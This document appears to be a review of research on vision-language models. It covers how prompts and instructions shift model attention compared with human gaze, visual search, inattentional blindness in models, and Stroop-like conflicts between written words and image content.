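A bistable image, such as the duck-rabbit, has two readings that people can't see at the same time. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on 29 such images. Most models clearly preferred one reading, and changes in brightness or tint hardly affected the preference, though rotation often did. Word choice mattered more. Replacing "beggar" with its synonym "panhandler" in the labels for a picture that shows either a beggar or a grimacing face shifted the models strongly towards the face. Varying the prompt across seven versions made little difference on average but a large difference for some models.

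Much of this looks like a language prior, a tendency to prefer certain words whatever the image shows. Models trained on the same images and captions but with different language models sometimes had almost opposite preferences. Most models' preferences changed little even at the strongest brightness and tint settings, which left a monochrome image.

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked for the point at which a model commits to one reading of an ambiguous image. With neutral prompts, LLaVA-1.6 almost never chose a reading for ten of the 83 images tested. It described a Necker cube, for instance, as a wireframe drawing. When the prompt asked which of the two readings was right, the model chose one for all ten. The encoder can't have caused that change, because it doesn't receive the prompt.

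Agate also looked for features in the encoder that respond to each reading, such as ducks or rabbits, and found both sets active in 50 of 69 images. That result is weaker than it seems, because Agate counted the duck features as active if they exceeded their median level in unambiguous pictures of rabbits. By that standard, up to half of ordinary rabbit pictures would also have active duck features. The duck-rabbit result is more convincing, with both sets active in all 12 pictures, although the 12 are variations on one idea.

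The prompt could act inside the language model by directing attention to the parts of the drawing that fit one reading. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* They used the duck-rabbit and, because models may have memorised it, 50 new images that change from one animal to another when rotated. Adding "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" to the prompt made "rabbit" more likely. The same hints had almost no effect on pictures that showed only a duck, so the image also had to support the reading, and a language prior alone can't explain the shift.

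If the hints worked by shifting attention, they would do so through the text tokens' queries, because the image tokens' keys are the same under every prompt. Takatsuki and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with a useful hint, but replaced the text tokens' queries to the image with those from a run with a useless hint, "It starts with 'x'". The replacement removed only about 3% of the useful hint's effect. Most of the effect came from processing among the text tokens, and information about the hint reached the last token mainly in layers 15 to 20.

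A red circle drawn on the picture near the rabbit's mouth made the answer "rabbit" more likely, and one near the duck's beak made "duck" more likely. The circle's effect broadly followed the balance between patches the model represented as bird and those it represented as rabbit. When the researchers erased the patches for one animal, the probability of naming that animal fell almost to zero. The model did use particular parts of the drawing, but the hint hardly changed which parts it attended to.

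The researchers found similar shifts in the answers of four models outside the LLaVA family, including Qwen2-VL, but tested the mechanism only in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. Their hints were also about the word to produce or its associations. An instruction to look at the left side of the drawing might depend much more on the queries.

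## How far instructions move attention in vision-language models

Instructions that make different parts of an image relevant shift attention much more than the duck-rabbit hints did, as Zhang's comparison of searching and memorising shows.

### Searching and memorising the same photographs

The two models were Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The human gaze data came from two public datasets. In the first, ten people looked for 18 kinds of object, such as clocks, ovens and sinks, and each photograph stayed on the screen until they had decided whether the object was there. In the second, ten other people studied the same photographs for five seconds each before a memory test. Of the 4,887 photographs, 2,474 contained the object.

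Zhang gave each model each prompt 20 times per photograph, kept the first five points of every answer and blurred them into a map. Zhang blurred people's fixations the same way. The table gives the average Pearson correlations between the models' maps and the human maps. "Search points" are the places a model named when told to search, and "search gaze" is where people looked when searching.

| Photographs and model | Search points, search gaze | Search points, memory gaze | Memory points, memory gaze | Memory points, search gaze |
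| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object present, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Object present, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Object absent, Qwen | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Object absent, Gemma | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

In every row, the points match people's gaze during the same task better than their gaze during the other task. The photographs and the model's training are the same under both prompts, so they cannot explain this pattern without the instruction.

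The highest correlations are the least informative because people looking for a stop sign soon look straight at it, so any model that can locate a stop sign will match them. When the photograph has no stop sign, a model can match people's search only by using knowledge of where stop signs usually are. The correlations with search gaze then fall to 0.45 and 0.40, but they are still roughly twice as high as those with memory gaze. The models therefore did more than locate the object named in the prompt.

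A model given no instruction can match people's gaze during the memory task about as well as Qwen does. Zhang quotes earlier results for DeepGaze II, a saliency model that learned from human gaze and takes no task as input. On the same dataset, its correlation with human gaze is 0.46 for the memory task, close to Qwen's 0.48, but only 0.24 for search when the object is present and 0.30 when it is absent. Another model, trained on gaze from this dataset, reaches 0.68 for search with the object present, 0.54 with it absent, and 0.59 for memorising. Qwen did better than that model when the object was present and worse in the other two cases.

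The table also shows the effect of changing only the model's prompt while the human gaze data stay the same. For Qwen, on photographs without the object, switching from the memory prompt to the search prompt raised the correlation with search gaze from 0.35 to 0.45 and lowered the correlation with memory gaze from 0.48 to 0.19. The search prompt therefore moved the points away from where people look when memorising more than towards where they look when searching.

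One reason may be that people's search is harder to predict when the object is missing. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer, 2026) trained a vision-language model on human gaze and compared its predictions with a baseline based only on people's general preference for looking at the centre. The model beat the baseline by 4.23 bits per fixation in searches where the object was present, 2.29 bits where it was absent, and 2.15 bits in the memory task. Each bit is a doubling of probability, so the model gave the places where people looked about 19, 5 and 4 times the baseline's probability.

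Even when the object was absent, the models' search points fit people's search gaze much better than their memory gaze. People therefore seem to have looked in different places in the two tasks, even though their fixations were equally predictable. Agrawal and colleagues conclude instead that people who can't find the object fall back on scanning the whole scene, much as they do without a target.

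### Which regions gain and lose attention

Zhang also made a contrast map for each photograph by subtracting the memory map from the search map. It is positive where searching drew more attention and negative where memorising did. If a model responds to the change of task as people do, its contrast map should resemble theirs.

When the object was present, the models' contrast maps correlated with people's at an average of 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma, and the correlation was positive for about 99% of photographs. When the object was absent, the averages fell to 0.31 and 0.25, and the correlation was positive for 92% and 87% of photographs. The average was above zero for every kind of object, so the result was not due to just a few easy targets.

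Centre bias makes zero too low a baseline for this test. People favoured the centre in both tasks, but somewhat less when searching, and the models favoured it only when memorising. Both contrast maps may therefore tend to be negative in the middle of the frame, so maps from unrelated photographs could correlate positively. Comparing a model's contrast map with people's map for a different photograph would show how much of the match comes from the centre. Centre bias could also account for part of the crossover, because central points will fit the more central memory gaze better than the search gaze. It can't easily explain the 0.73 correlation for search when the object was present, since that requires the points to be on the object.

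Qwen's written reasoning supports the idea that it used knowledge of the scene. When searching a picture of a buffet for a bottle that wasn't there, it suggested looking behind a stack of plates, because bottles often stand near serving areas. When memorising the same picture, it mentioned an eye-catching pineapple pie. To test this across the photographs without the object, Zhang used a small language model to turn sentences from the reasoning into vectors, then measured how similar these were to the name of the object and to seven words for visual prominence, such as "salient" and "striking".

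The written reasoning was closer to the object's name under the search prompt (by about 0.035 in cosine similarity) and closer to the prominence words under the memory prompt (by about 0.056). Zhang had first deleted the object's name from the sentences, so repeating it could not have caused the first difference. The second difference is less certain because the memory prompt mentions attention, and Zhang did not remove phrases that echo it. Zhang acknowledges that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the points.

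In its reasoning, Qwen often concluded that the object was absent before listing places where it might have been, whereas a person has to look at places to find out whether the object is there. This may be why the order of the models' points poorly matched the order in which people searched. Zhang compared the first five points with people's first five fixations, scoring how much one sequence would have to change to become the other. For searches, the real order of the points scored hardly better than a random shuffle of the same points. For memorising, its advantage over the shuffle was larger but still small.

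The prompts could also have contributed to this. Both had the model rank places from most to least likely to hold the object or to draw attention, rather than in the order it would look at them. A person might well check a less likely place first because it is closer to where they are already looking.

### Memorising is also a task

Zhang calls the memory condition "free viewing", as the dataset does, but the people in it had a goal. In *Task Instruction Affects Eye Movements Toward Low Salient Items*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2024) recorded people's gaze on 96 scenes, both when they were memorising and when they were simply looking. Memorising increased the number of fixations on objects of low salience by 13% and the duration of fixations on them by 42%. People who expect a memory test have a reason to look at inconspicuous things, since the test may cover them. Zhao and colleagues point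 out that a well-known benchmark for saliency models also used gaze from a memory task, so it could penalise a model for predicting salience correctly.

Memorising also differs from searching in how long people look. According to *Fixation durations in scene viewing*, Castelhano and colleagues found that people spent longer on objects when memorising a scene than when searching it, although their individual fixations were not longer. Mills and colleagues, however, found longer individual fixations for memorising and free viewing than for searching or judging how pleasant a scene was. Zhang's human maps are based on the number of fixations, not their duration, so they leave out this effect of the task.

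Replacing the memory prompt with "look at the picture" might not remove the goal either. In *Why We Look Where We Look*, Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an artificial viewer that, like people, sees sharply only near the points it has fixated. They trained it to choose fixations that would help a vision-language model describe the scene, without using any human gaze data. They compared its fixations with those of 50 people who looked freely at 147 scenes. Like the participants, it often looked at people, text and objects that someone was holding.

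Versions trained to find the smallest object or to classify the scene matched people less well. Understanding the scene may therefore be the task people set themselves when nobody gives them one. The evidence is indirect, since a good match in behaviour doesn't prove that people have that goal.

Free viewing may still be a reasonable baseline for simpler pictures. *Evaluating the contributions of top-down and bottom-up processing on eye movements* defends its use in an experiment with drawings of turtles on a beach. The turtles differed in contrast and colour but hardly in meaning, so meaning was unlikely to explain which ones people looked at. Zhang's photographs contain many kinds of objects, so the same defence would not work for them.

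Zhang's experiment compares two goals. It shows that changing the goal changes the points, but it does not show what the models would favour without a goal. It also does not isolate the influence of salience, because the photographs were not balanced for it.

Balance matters because search targets often stand out. *Salience bias during visual search in natural scenes* (Gu and Gardner, 2026) analysed published search data and found that salient places biased people's fixations, most strongly at the start of a search, and that salience alone could locate targets in natural scenes better than chance. In Zhang's photographs, a model may match people's search partly because the model's points and people's fixations both tend to land on conspicuous objects. This could raise the correlations for search, but it can't explain why the same model gave different points in the same photograph when the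 prompt changed.

### From named points to internal attention

The points are part of a model's answer. A model could work out in words that bottles are usually on tables and then give the coordinates of a table, even if its attention weights did not favour the table when it first processed the prompt. Zhang therefore also made maps from the attention weights to the image, using the weights from the object's name for searching and from the word "remember" for memorising. The table gives the correlations between these maps and human gaze.

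| Photographs and model | Search map, search gaze | Search map, memory gaze | Memory map, memory gaze | Memory map, search gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object present, Qwen | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Object present, Gemma | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Object absent, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Object absent, Gemma | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The crossover still appears in every row, but it is much weaker when the object is absent. Qwen's search map then correlates with search gaze at only 0.21, barely more than with memory gaze, while its memory map correlates with search gaze at 0.29. It is hard to argue from these numbers that the search prompt brought Qwen's internal attention closer to where people search for a missing object. The search map could still be the more search-like of the two if it is noisier, since noise lowers all of a map's correlations.

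Zhang also used different layers for the two tasks, which makes the maps hard to compare. Layer 24 of Qwen, which produced the memory map, might produce much the same map under the search prompt. Comparing attention from the same word in the same layers under both prompts would settle this. The maps show that some attention weights in the models resemble human gaze in each task, but not that the instruction changed any particular set of weights.

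A model's internal attention may also have different position biases from the points it names. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that several vision-language models give disproportionate attention to the border of the image, while the regions that people mark as relevant are mostly nearer the centre. Some high attention weights don't respond to the prompt at all. In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed only the object named in a sentence about an image and found the highest attention on the same regions each time. Zhang's method reduces this problem by subtracting the attention from other words. It also sets the weights to zero in two corners that act as attention sinks.

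### Changing the question and keeping the readout

In *VisionQ*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unmatched layers by always averaging attention over the same layers. They tested three small models: Gemma-4-E2B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of Gemma-4-E4B that they had trained to judge pictures. For each question about a photograph, they measured attention from the position where the answer begins and marked the quarter of the image that received the most.

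The overlap between two questions is the area their marked regions share divided by the total area those regions cover. Two randomly chosen quarters of the image would share 1/16 of it and cover 7/16, an overlap of about 14%. The table gives the range across the three models, measured on 200 photographs.

| What changed | Overlap between the most attended regions |
| --- | --- |
| Only the wording of the question | 76–78% |
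| The question | 27–29% |
| The question and the photograph | 17–22% |

Changing only the question moved attention almost as far as changing both the question and the photograph. Rewording the question moved it far less, so most of the change came from the question's meaning. This is stronger evidence than Zhang's maps that an instruction can redirect attention inside a model.

This evidence still comes from selected layers, which Vu and colleagues chose because attention there tended to fall on the part of the image that contained the answer. Other layers may respond much less to the question. All three models also belong to the Gemma family, but the effect is so large that it would be surprising if it were limited to that family. Vu and colleagues also blocked the question's tokens from attending to the image, which lowered the probability of the answer by 25% to 35%, compared with 3% to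 6% when they blocked random text tokens.

The same models' attention hardly moved when a different part of the instruction changed, namely the criterion for choosing the best picture. Each image contained several pictures, such as 3D reconstructions, that competing computer programs had made from the same input. The models were told to choose the best one by a criterion such as sharpness or completeness. In the model trained as a judge, the attention map overlapped the original by 67% to 71% after the criterion changed, compared with 78% after rewording it and 31% with a different image.

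Vu and colleagues suggest this is because a criterion applies to a whole picture, so the model has to examine every picture whichever criterion it uses. People's gaze can be similar across tasks for the same reason, as it was when viewers of Repin's painting judged the ages of the people in it and remembered their clothes. But the models also seem to have made little use of the criterion. The trained judge chose correctly 58.9% of the time when given the right criterion and 60.2% of the time when asked only which picture was better.

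A small shift in attention can therefore mean that both instructions require looking at the same places or that the model is not responding to the difference between them. Accuracy helps distinguish these explanations only if the instructions have different right answers. In this test, the picture that was best by one criterion may often have been best by the others too. Vu and colleagues propose a set of comparisons in which the best picture depends on the criterion.

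Conversely, attention can shift even when the relevant part of the image stays the same, as it did between question formats in *Tinted Frames*. Fan and colleagues traced that shift to roughly layers 12 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In earlier layers, attention was similar for every kind of question.

They also tested whether the shift affected the answers. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, they raised the attention on the relevant object towards its level for open-ended questions, while keeping the total attention on the image the same. The gains were modest. On a test of small details in large photographs, accuracy rose by 2.0 percentage points for yes-or-no questions and 2.9 for multiple-choice questions. On questions about everyday photographs, it rose by about 1.3 points for both types. Increasing the attention on the whole image, without changing its distribution, helped with small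 details but hardly at all with everyday photographs.

An instruction about how to answer can have a similar effect. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) compared prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning with prompts asking for a direct answer. Reasoning spread attention away from the regions relevant to the question and lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs. A prompt that guided the model towards the relevant region made attention more concentrated again and improved accuracy. Zhang's attention maps would not show any such change in Qwen, because they were recorded while the model processed the prompt, before it wrote its reasoning.

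### Predicting gaze with and without the task

If tasks affect gaze by changing which information people need, the best predictor of gaze should also change with the task. Greene and Hansen (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Gaze Prediction from Language-Based Scene Semantics*, tested this with three kinds of written description. One kind described the objects in a scene, another how to move through it, and the third its aesthetic qualities. For each kind, they trained a network to predict the description's vector from the image. They then traced each prediction back to the parts of the image it depended on, giving three maps of every scene. They used these, along with a saliency map and centre bias, to predict people's fixations.

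When people walked freely around a pond on a university campus, the navigation map predicted their gaze best, with an NSS of 0.43. When people searched photographs for objects, the object map did best, with an NSS of 0.81 if the object was present and 1.23 if it was absent. The object map may do worse when the object is present because people look straight at it once they find it, and the map doesn't depend on which object they are looking for.

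Language can therefore supply information about task-relevant places that a saliency map lacks. But the two tasks used different scenes, so the navigation map might have predicted gaze around the pond better under any task, because paths and obstacles matter more there than in a kitchen. Separating the effects of task and scene would require people to do both tasks in the same scenes. The system also receives no instruction. Greene and Hansen learned which map worked best by fitting all of them to human gaze, whereas Zhang's models had only the prompt to guide them.

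TDSal, by contrast, takes a written task as input and learns directly from human gaze during that task. Mizrakli and Capin (2026) trained it on gaze from four tasks, with 1,968 image-task pairs in total. The model represents visual information as a 12-by-12 grid of tokens and adds one token for the task. A transformer layer mixes these tokens, and the rest of the network turns the result into a map of where people are likely to look. On pairs held out of training, its maps had a correlation of 0.64 with maps of where people looked.

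The full model's high scores can't be evidence that it used the task, because a version without the task input did just as well. That version scored slightly better on five of the seven measures, including a correlation of 0.651 compared with 0.644 for the full model in the same comparison. Mizrakli and Capin trained each version only once, so such small differences could be chance. They argue that overall scores can miss whether the map changes appropriately with the task, and their examples do show the predictions shifting between prompts.

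This could happen in at least two ways. People may look at mostly the same places in all four tasks, in which case one map per image would be nearly enough. The random split into training and test pairs may also have put the same image in both sets under different tasks, so the model could reuse what it had learned about that image. Giving the full model the wrong task for each test image would be a more direct test. If its predictions didn't get worse, the task wasn't helping it predict gaze. Zhang's crossover includes this kind of comparison, which makes its lower correlations more informative about instructions than TDSal's.

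A model's attention can match human gaze better while responding less to the task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared models on two tasks, describing images in general terms and describing what was happening socially. Models that generated text with an LSTM, an older design, reached 81% to 89% of the level of agreement between people's gaze, while models that used transformers reached 47% to 74%. But the LSTM models' attention maps were diffuse and hardly changed between the two tasks, while the transformer models' maps were more concentrated and changed more.

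## Whether salient objects get through a narrow instruction

An instruction can move a model's attention to a different part of a photograph, but a conspicuous object might still draw attention even when the instruction gives no reason to attend to it. This is difficult to test with photographs because it is hard to say how much each object stands out. In a display of simple shapes, a researcher can set one item's salience exactly by choosing the items around it.

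### Pop-out and conjunction search

In pop-out search, the target differs from all the other items in one feature, like a green circle among red circles. In conjunction search, only a combination of features distinguishes the target. For example, a green L among red Ls and green Ts has the same colour as the Ts and the same shape as the other Ls.

The pop-out target, a green circle, stands out more than the green L when rarity is scored as −log₂ p, where p is the share of items that have a given feature. The circle's colour scores 2.3 among four red circles and 5.7 among 50. The L's colour and shape each score less than 1, however many letters there are, because more than half of the letters have each feature.

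People find a pop-out target equally fast however many items are in the display (its set size). In conjunction search, their reaction times rise roughly in a straight line as set size grows. They may be checking items one by one, but a system that handles all items at once with limited capacity could produce a similar rise. The rise is usually about twice as steep when there is no target, because people can stop once they find a target but must check more of the display to rule one out. If they see the display only briefly, their accuracy falls with set size instead. Most studies of models also measure accuracy, since a model that answers in a single pass can't take longer over a hard display.

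The instruction names the target in both kinds of search. In pop-out search, the target is also the salient item, so a model's success shows that salience can help it follow an instruction, but not that salience can override one.

### Four studies of search in models

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on flat shapes and on 3D scenes. Each image had 4 to 50 distractors, and half also contained a target. All four models were perfect at pop-out search, however many objects the image contained. In conjunction search they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, but accuracy dropped substantially with more objects.

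Campbell and colleagues attribute this to the binding problem. If a model represents colours and shapes separately and uses the same resources for every object, it can pair the wrong colour and shape and report a green L that isn't there. In the flat displays, the pop-out items were circles and the conjunction items were letters, so the results may differ simply because letters are harder. The 3D displays showed the same pattern, and they are a fairer comparison because the target was a red sphere in both tasks.

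*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) varied salience in steps. The model had to say which quarter of the image contained the one circle that was larger than the rest, with up to 49 distractors. GPT-4o was right 43% of the time for the smallest size difference, 72% for the middle one and 83% for the largest, compared with 25% for guessing. The number of distractors had no clear effect on its accuracy at the largest size difference, but it did at the other two. The task was the same throughout, so the improvement is an effect of salience. Ninety people who were shown the displays briefly had a similar pattern of results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also did better with larger targets, but its accuracy fell as distractors were added, even for the largest targets. Llama 3.2 90B did poorly throughout.

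In a second test, the models looked for a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 distractors. When the target had its own colour (a pop-out search), GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, regardless of the number of distractors. Its accuracy fell as distractors were added when all the digits had the same colour, or when only a combination of colour and shape marked the target (a conjunction search). Training it on 100 examples of the same-colour task improved its accuracy substantially, but not to the level it reached in pop-out searches. Llama 90B resolved pop-out searches in earlier layers than conjunction searches.

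A third test used discs shaded to look like spheres lit from one side. GPT-4o found the odd one out 73% of the time when it was lit from below and 55% when it was lit from above. People also found the one lit from below more easily. Light usually comes from above in photographs, so what stands out to a model may depend on what it has learned as well as on contrast.

When a model reasons in writing before answering, the amount of reasoning can substitute for reaction time. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, counted the reasoning tokens that models used to look for a red T. The other letters were black Ts in pop-out search, and a mix of red Ls and black Ts in conjunction search. Each display had 4 to 32 letters in all. Every model was perfect at pop-out search and used almost no extra reasoning tokens as the number of letters grew. In conjunction search with a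 target present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added letter. Across 16 conditions, its average token count correlated at 0.73 with people's average reaction time in an earlier experiment.

Token counts are useful only if the model does some reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8, which sets its own amount of reasoning, used a median of about five tokens, and its token counts had a correlation of only 0.21 with reaction time. A model might also write more about busier pictures without searching them any harder. Wick did rule out trouble reading small letters as the cause of the extra tokens, because GPT-5.5 used at least as many tokens on sharp displays as on mildly blurred ones.

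In conjunction search, people's reaction times rose by 9.2 milliseconds per item when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using 5.0 extra tokens per item when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. Wick suggests that the models spend their effort confirming a target they have found rather than checking thoroughly that there is none. But when the target was a T among Ls and all the letters were black, GPT-5.5, like people, used more extra tokens per item without a target (12.5) than with one (3.8), so the reversal can't be a general feature of how this model searches.

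Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave 1,250 people and three Google models the same images of 4 to 256 items. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, and Gemma 3 27B. The target was always a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in 3D scenes. When its colour was unique, the models made errors on fewer than 5% of images, regardless of the number of items. In the hardest conjunction searches, their error rate reached 40% to 50%. Across 18 types of display, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with people's reaction times.

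One pair of displays shows that people and models can find the same searches hard without selecting items in the same way. In the first, the target was a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. In the second, blue circles replaced some of each. With 128 items, someone who attends only to yellow ones has 42 circles to check in the second display instead of 64. People found the second display easier, but the models made more errors on it. This suggests that the models didn't use the word "yellow" to narrow their search as people did. The errors could also come from how the models decided on an answer, because they tended to say "present" for these displays whether or not there was a target.

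The stronger models in all four studies found a uniquely coloured target among any number of distractors, but they had more difficulty with conjunction search as displays grew. Newer models have improved on the low accuracy of earlier ones. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was at chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time.

The models' errors differed between studies. Wick's models mostly missed targets and almost never reported one that wasn't there. In the simplest conjunction search, the Google models missed at most 9% of targets, but with 256 items they reported a target in more than half of the displays that had none. In the hardest 3D search, they made the opposite error, missing up to 79% of targets. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues liken their result to Wick's reversal, but Wick's reversal was in how much the models reasoned, not in their errors. People made fewer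 errors on displays without a target, and took longer over them in all but the easiest searches.

### Objects the instruction does not mention

A harder test is to add a salient object unrelated to the instruction, as in the human experiments on capture. In the best-known human example, observers count basketball passes while a person in a gorilla suit walks through the scene. About half fail to report the gorilla, an effect called inattentional blindness.

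In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) adapted this to chest images. Shin made 48 pictures from 12 images by adding either a yellow star or a faint, translucent disc to the left or right lung. Each object was 4% as wide as the image. Shin used two instructions, one to count the pairs of ribs carefully and one to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. Two language models judged whether each answer mentioned the object.

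After the experiment, Shin audited the 12 images and found that two were duplicates. Two others were a labelled anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment, which left eight different radiographs. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers that mentioned the object, first when the model was counting ribs and then when it was describing the picture.

| Model | Star, all 12 images | Star, eight radiographs | Disc, eight radiographs |
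| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0%, 96% | 0%, 94% | 0%, 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0%, 79% | 0%, 88% | 0%, 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54%, 88% | 56%, 94% | 81%, 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50%, 79% | 50%, 88% | 50%, 81% |

The large gaps for the two OpenAI models remain after the audit, but the two Claude models' differences for the disc are no longer statistically significant with eight radiographs. Salience also didn't determine which objects were mentioned. While counting, Sonnet mentioned the faint disc more often than the yellow star, possibly because a disc on a lung looks more like a medical finding.

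The description task asks for artificial objects, which makes the star part of the goal, so it isn't a neutral baseline. It also encouraged false reports, which no model made while counting. GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time on images without an added object, compared with 86% on images with one. The models could therefore detect the objects, but a plain request to describe the image would better show how often they mention them unprompted.

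A sceptic could say that the models left out the star only because they were following an instruction to count ribs. Shin replies that people miss the gorilla for the same reason, because an experimenter told them to count passes. The instruction narrows the observer's focus, so following it is not a rival explanation. The description task shows that the model could have reported the object.

This reply justifies comparing the behaviour, but in the human experiments, researchers also ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything unusual, and many say no. Shin's experiment doesn't include this step. Asking a model the same question after it had counted the ribs wouldn't be an equivalent test, because a person has to answer from memory, while the model still has the image tokens in its input and can attend to them again.

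Shin's experiments with text also suggest that the instruction mainly restricts what a model reports. The models were given written descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding 8% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when asked for all significant findings. There was no image, so the omission can't have been a failure of visual attention, and Shin also attributes the effect to reporting rather than perception. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the second finding 96% of the time even when told not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 never mentioned it when asked one narrow question about the nodule, but did so 88% of the time when asked three, which led to longer answers.

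### Attending without reporting

People can also look at something and not report it. Shin describes an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan failed to report a picture of a gorilla in it, although many of them had looked straight at it. Fixation maps for those who looked at it would have highlighted the gorilla.

In a model that takes the image before the question, the star's image tokens are the same under both instructions, so the counting task can't have removed the star from them. The instruction might keep the text tokens from attending to the star's patches, or the text tokens might attend to those patches and the answer still leave the star out. In either case, the model would give a rib count and not mention the star.

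Objects that a model rarely mentions can still affect it. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that visual distractors lowered accuracy, although the models' written reasoning rarely mentioned them. Adding one distractor also raised the share of attention on the image from 0.96% to 2.04%, but that share covers the whole image, so the extra attention may not have gone to the distractor. In text-only models, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a concept the model had been told not to mention could still be read from its internal vectors, even when the model obeyed.

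To test whether the star drew attention, a researcher could compare how much attention the same patches receive with and without it, under both instructions. Suppose those patches receive 0.2% of the attention on the image without the star and 1% with it. If the increase also appears while the model counts ribs, the star drew attention despite the instruction, though that would not show that the model had identified it as a star.

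Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, describe a way to test for identification. They take a vector h from inside the model and score every word w in its vocabulary:

score(w) = u_w · Norm(Jh)

J is a matrix that estimates, averaged over many examples, how a change in h would affect the model's final vector. Norm is the model's usual rescaling of that vector, and u_w is the vector the model uses to score w as its next word. If "star" ranked near the top just before the model gave its rib count, the concept would have reached that point even though the model did not report it. Huang and Wang found that the question changes which concepts rank highly, so one could compare the rank of "star" under Shin's two instructions.

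Information can also be readable inside a model without affecting its answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which of four shapes in one image matched a marked shape in another. The model was right 41% of the time, while a simple classifier that used the model's internal vector at the point of answering was right 64% of the time. Removing or amplifying the information the classifier used changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. So even if a classifier could read "star" from the model's vectors, showing that the star affects the answer would take a causal test, such as blocking attention to the star's patches and checking whether the rib count changes.

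A classifier can also test whether a model has marked an object as relevant, if the model takes the instruction before the image. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, trained one to tell from an object's image tokens whether the question concerned that object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it did no better than chance in the early layers but succeeded in the middle and later ones. When the text only described the objects, it stayed at chance in every layer. Adding this relevance signal to an object the question didn't concern, or removing it from one it did, changed the model's count as intended about 60% of the time and its answers about position almost always. Finding the signal on the star during the rib count would mean that the model had marked the star as relevant and then left it out. If the signal was absent, the star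 could still have drawn attention without being marked as relevant.

### Written words as a source of capture

Written words can affect a model's answer even when the model is told to ignore them. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* with the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in a different colour, such as "RED" in blue ink. People asked for the ink colour are slower and make more mistakes when the word conflicts with it.

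When the word and ink colour in an image conflicted, CLIP chose the caption with the right word for 97.8% of images, but the caption with the right ink colour for only 20.0%. Its image vectors reflect the word much more strongly than the colour. This isn't a failure to follow an instruction, because CLIP's image encoder doesn't receive one.

A vision-language model receives an instruction, but that may not help it ignore a distracting part of the image. When asked directly for the ink colour, Qwen2-VL-7B named it correctly for 60.0% of the images in which the written word conflicted with the colour. When the prompt also told it to ignore the written word, accuracy fell to 31.1%. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may have drawn attention to it. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97% across other wordings, so the comparison can't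 isolate the effect of that phrase.

The words' visual salience can't fully explain their effect. When the researchers replaced them with scrambled letters in the same font, size, position and ink, CLIP's answers matched the ink colour about 78% of the time. Lower contrast did weaken the effect of real words, but it also made them harder to read. The effect seems to depend on what the model has learned about words, so it is more like selection history than salience. It also might not show up in an attention map, because the word and its colour occupy the same patches.

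The preference for words is common but not universal. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) tested 47 models on pictures in which a written word conflicted with the object shown, and 35 were clearly better at answering questions about the word than about the object.

In *Cure or Poison?* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025), the researchers asked models whether a particular object was in a photograph and also printed the question in a white strip below the photograph. The printed question lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 84.0% to 64.0% and InstructBLIP's from 74.4% to 63.2%, but raised Qwen2.5-VL's from 80.2% to 83.0%. A blank strip had almost no effect on any of them, so the changes came from the text.

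LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and InstructBLIP uses a closely related one. In one example image, attention in CLIP's last layer was concentrated on the text within the image, although earlier layers gave similar maps with and without that text. Attention was also measured in 35 images, but only as the weight that each patch gave to itself. The text patches scored highly, which shows that they kept much of their own information but doesn't show that other patches attended to them.

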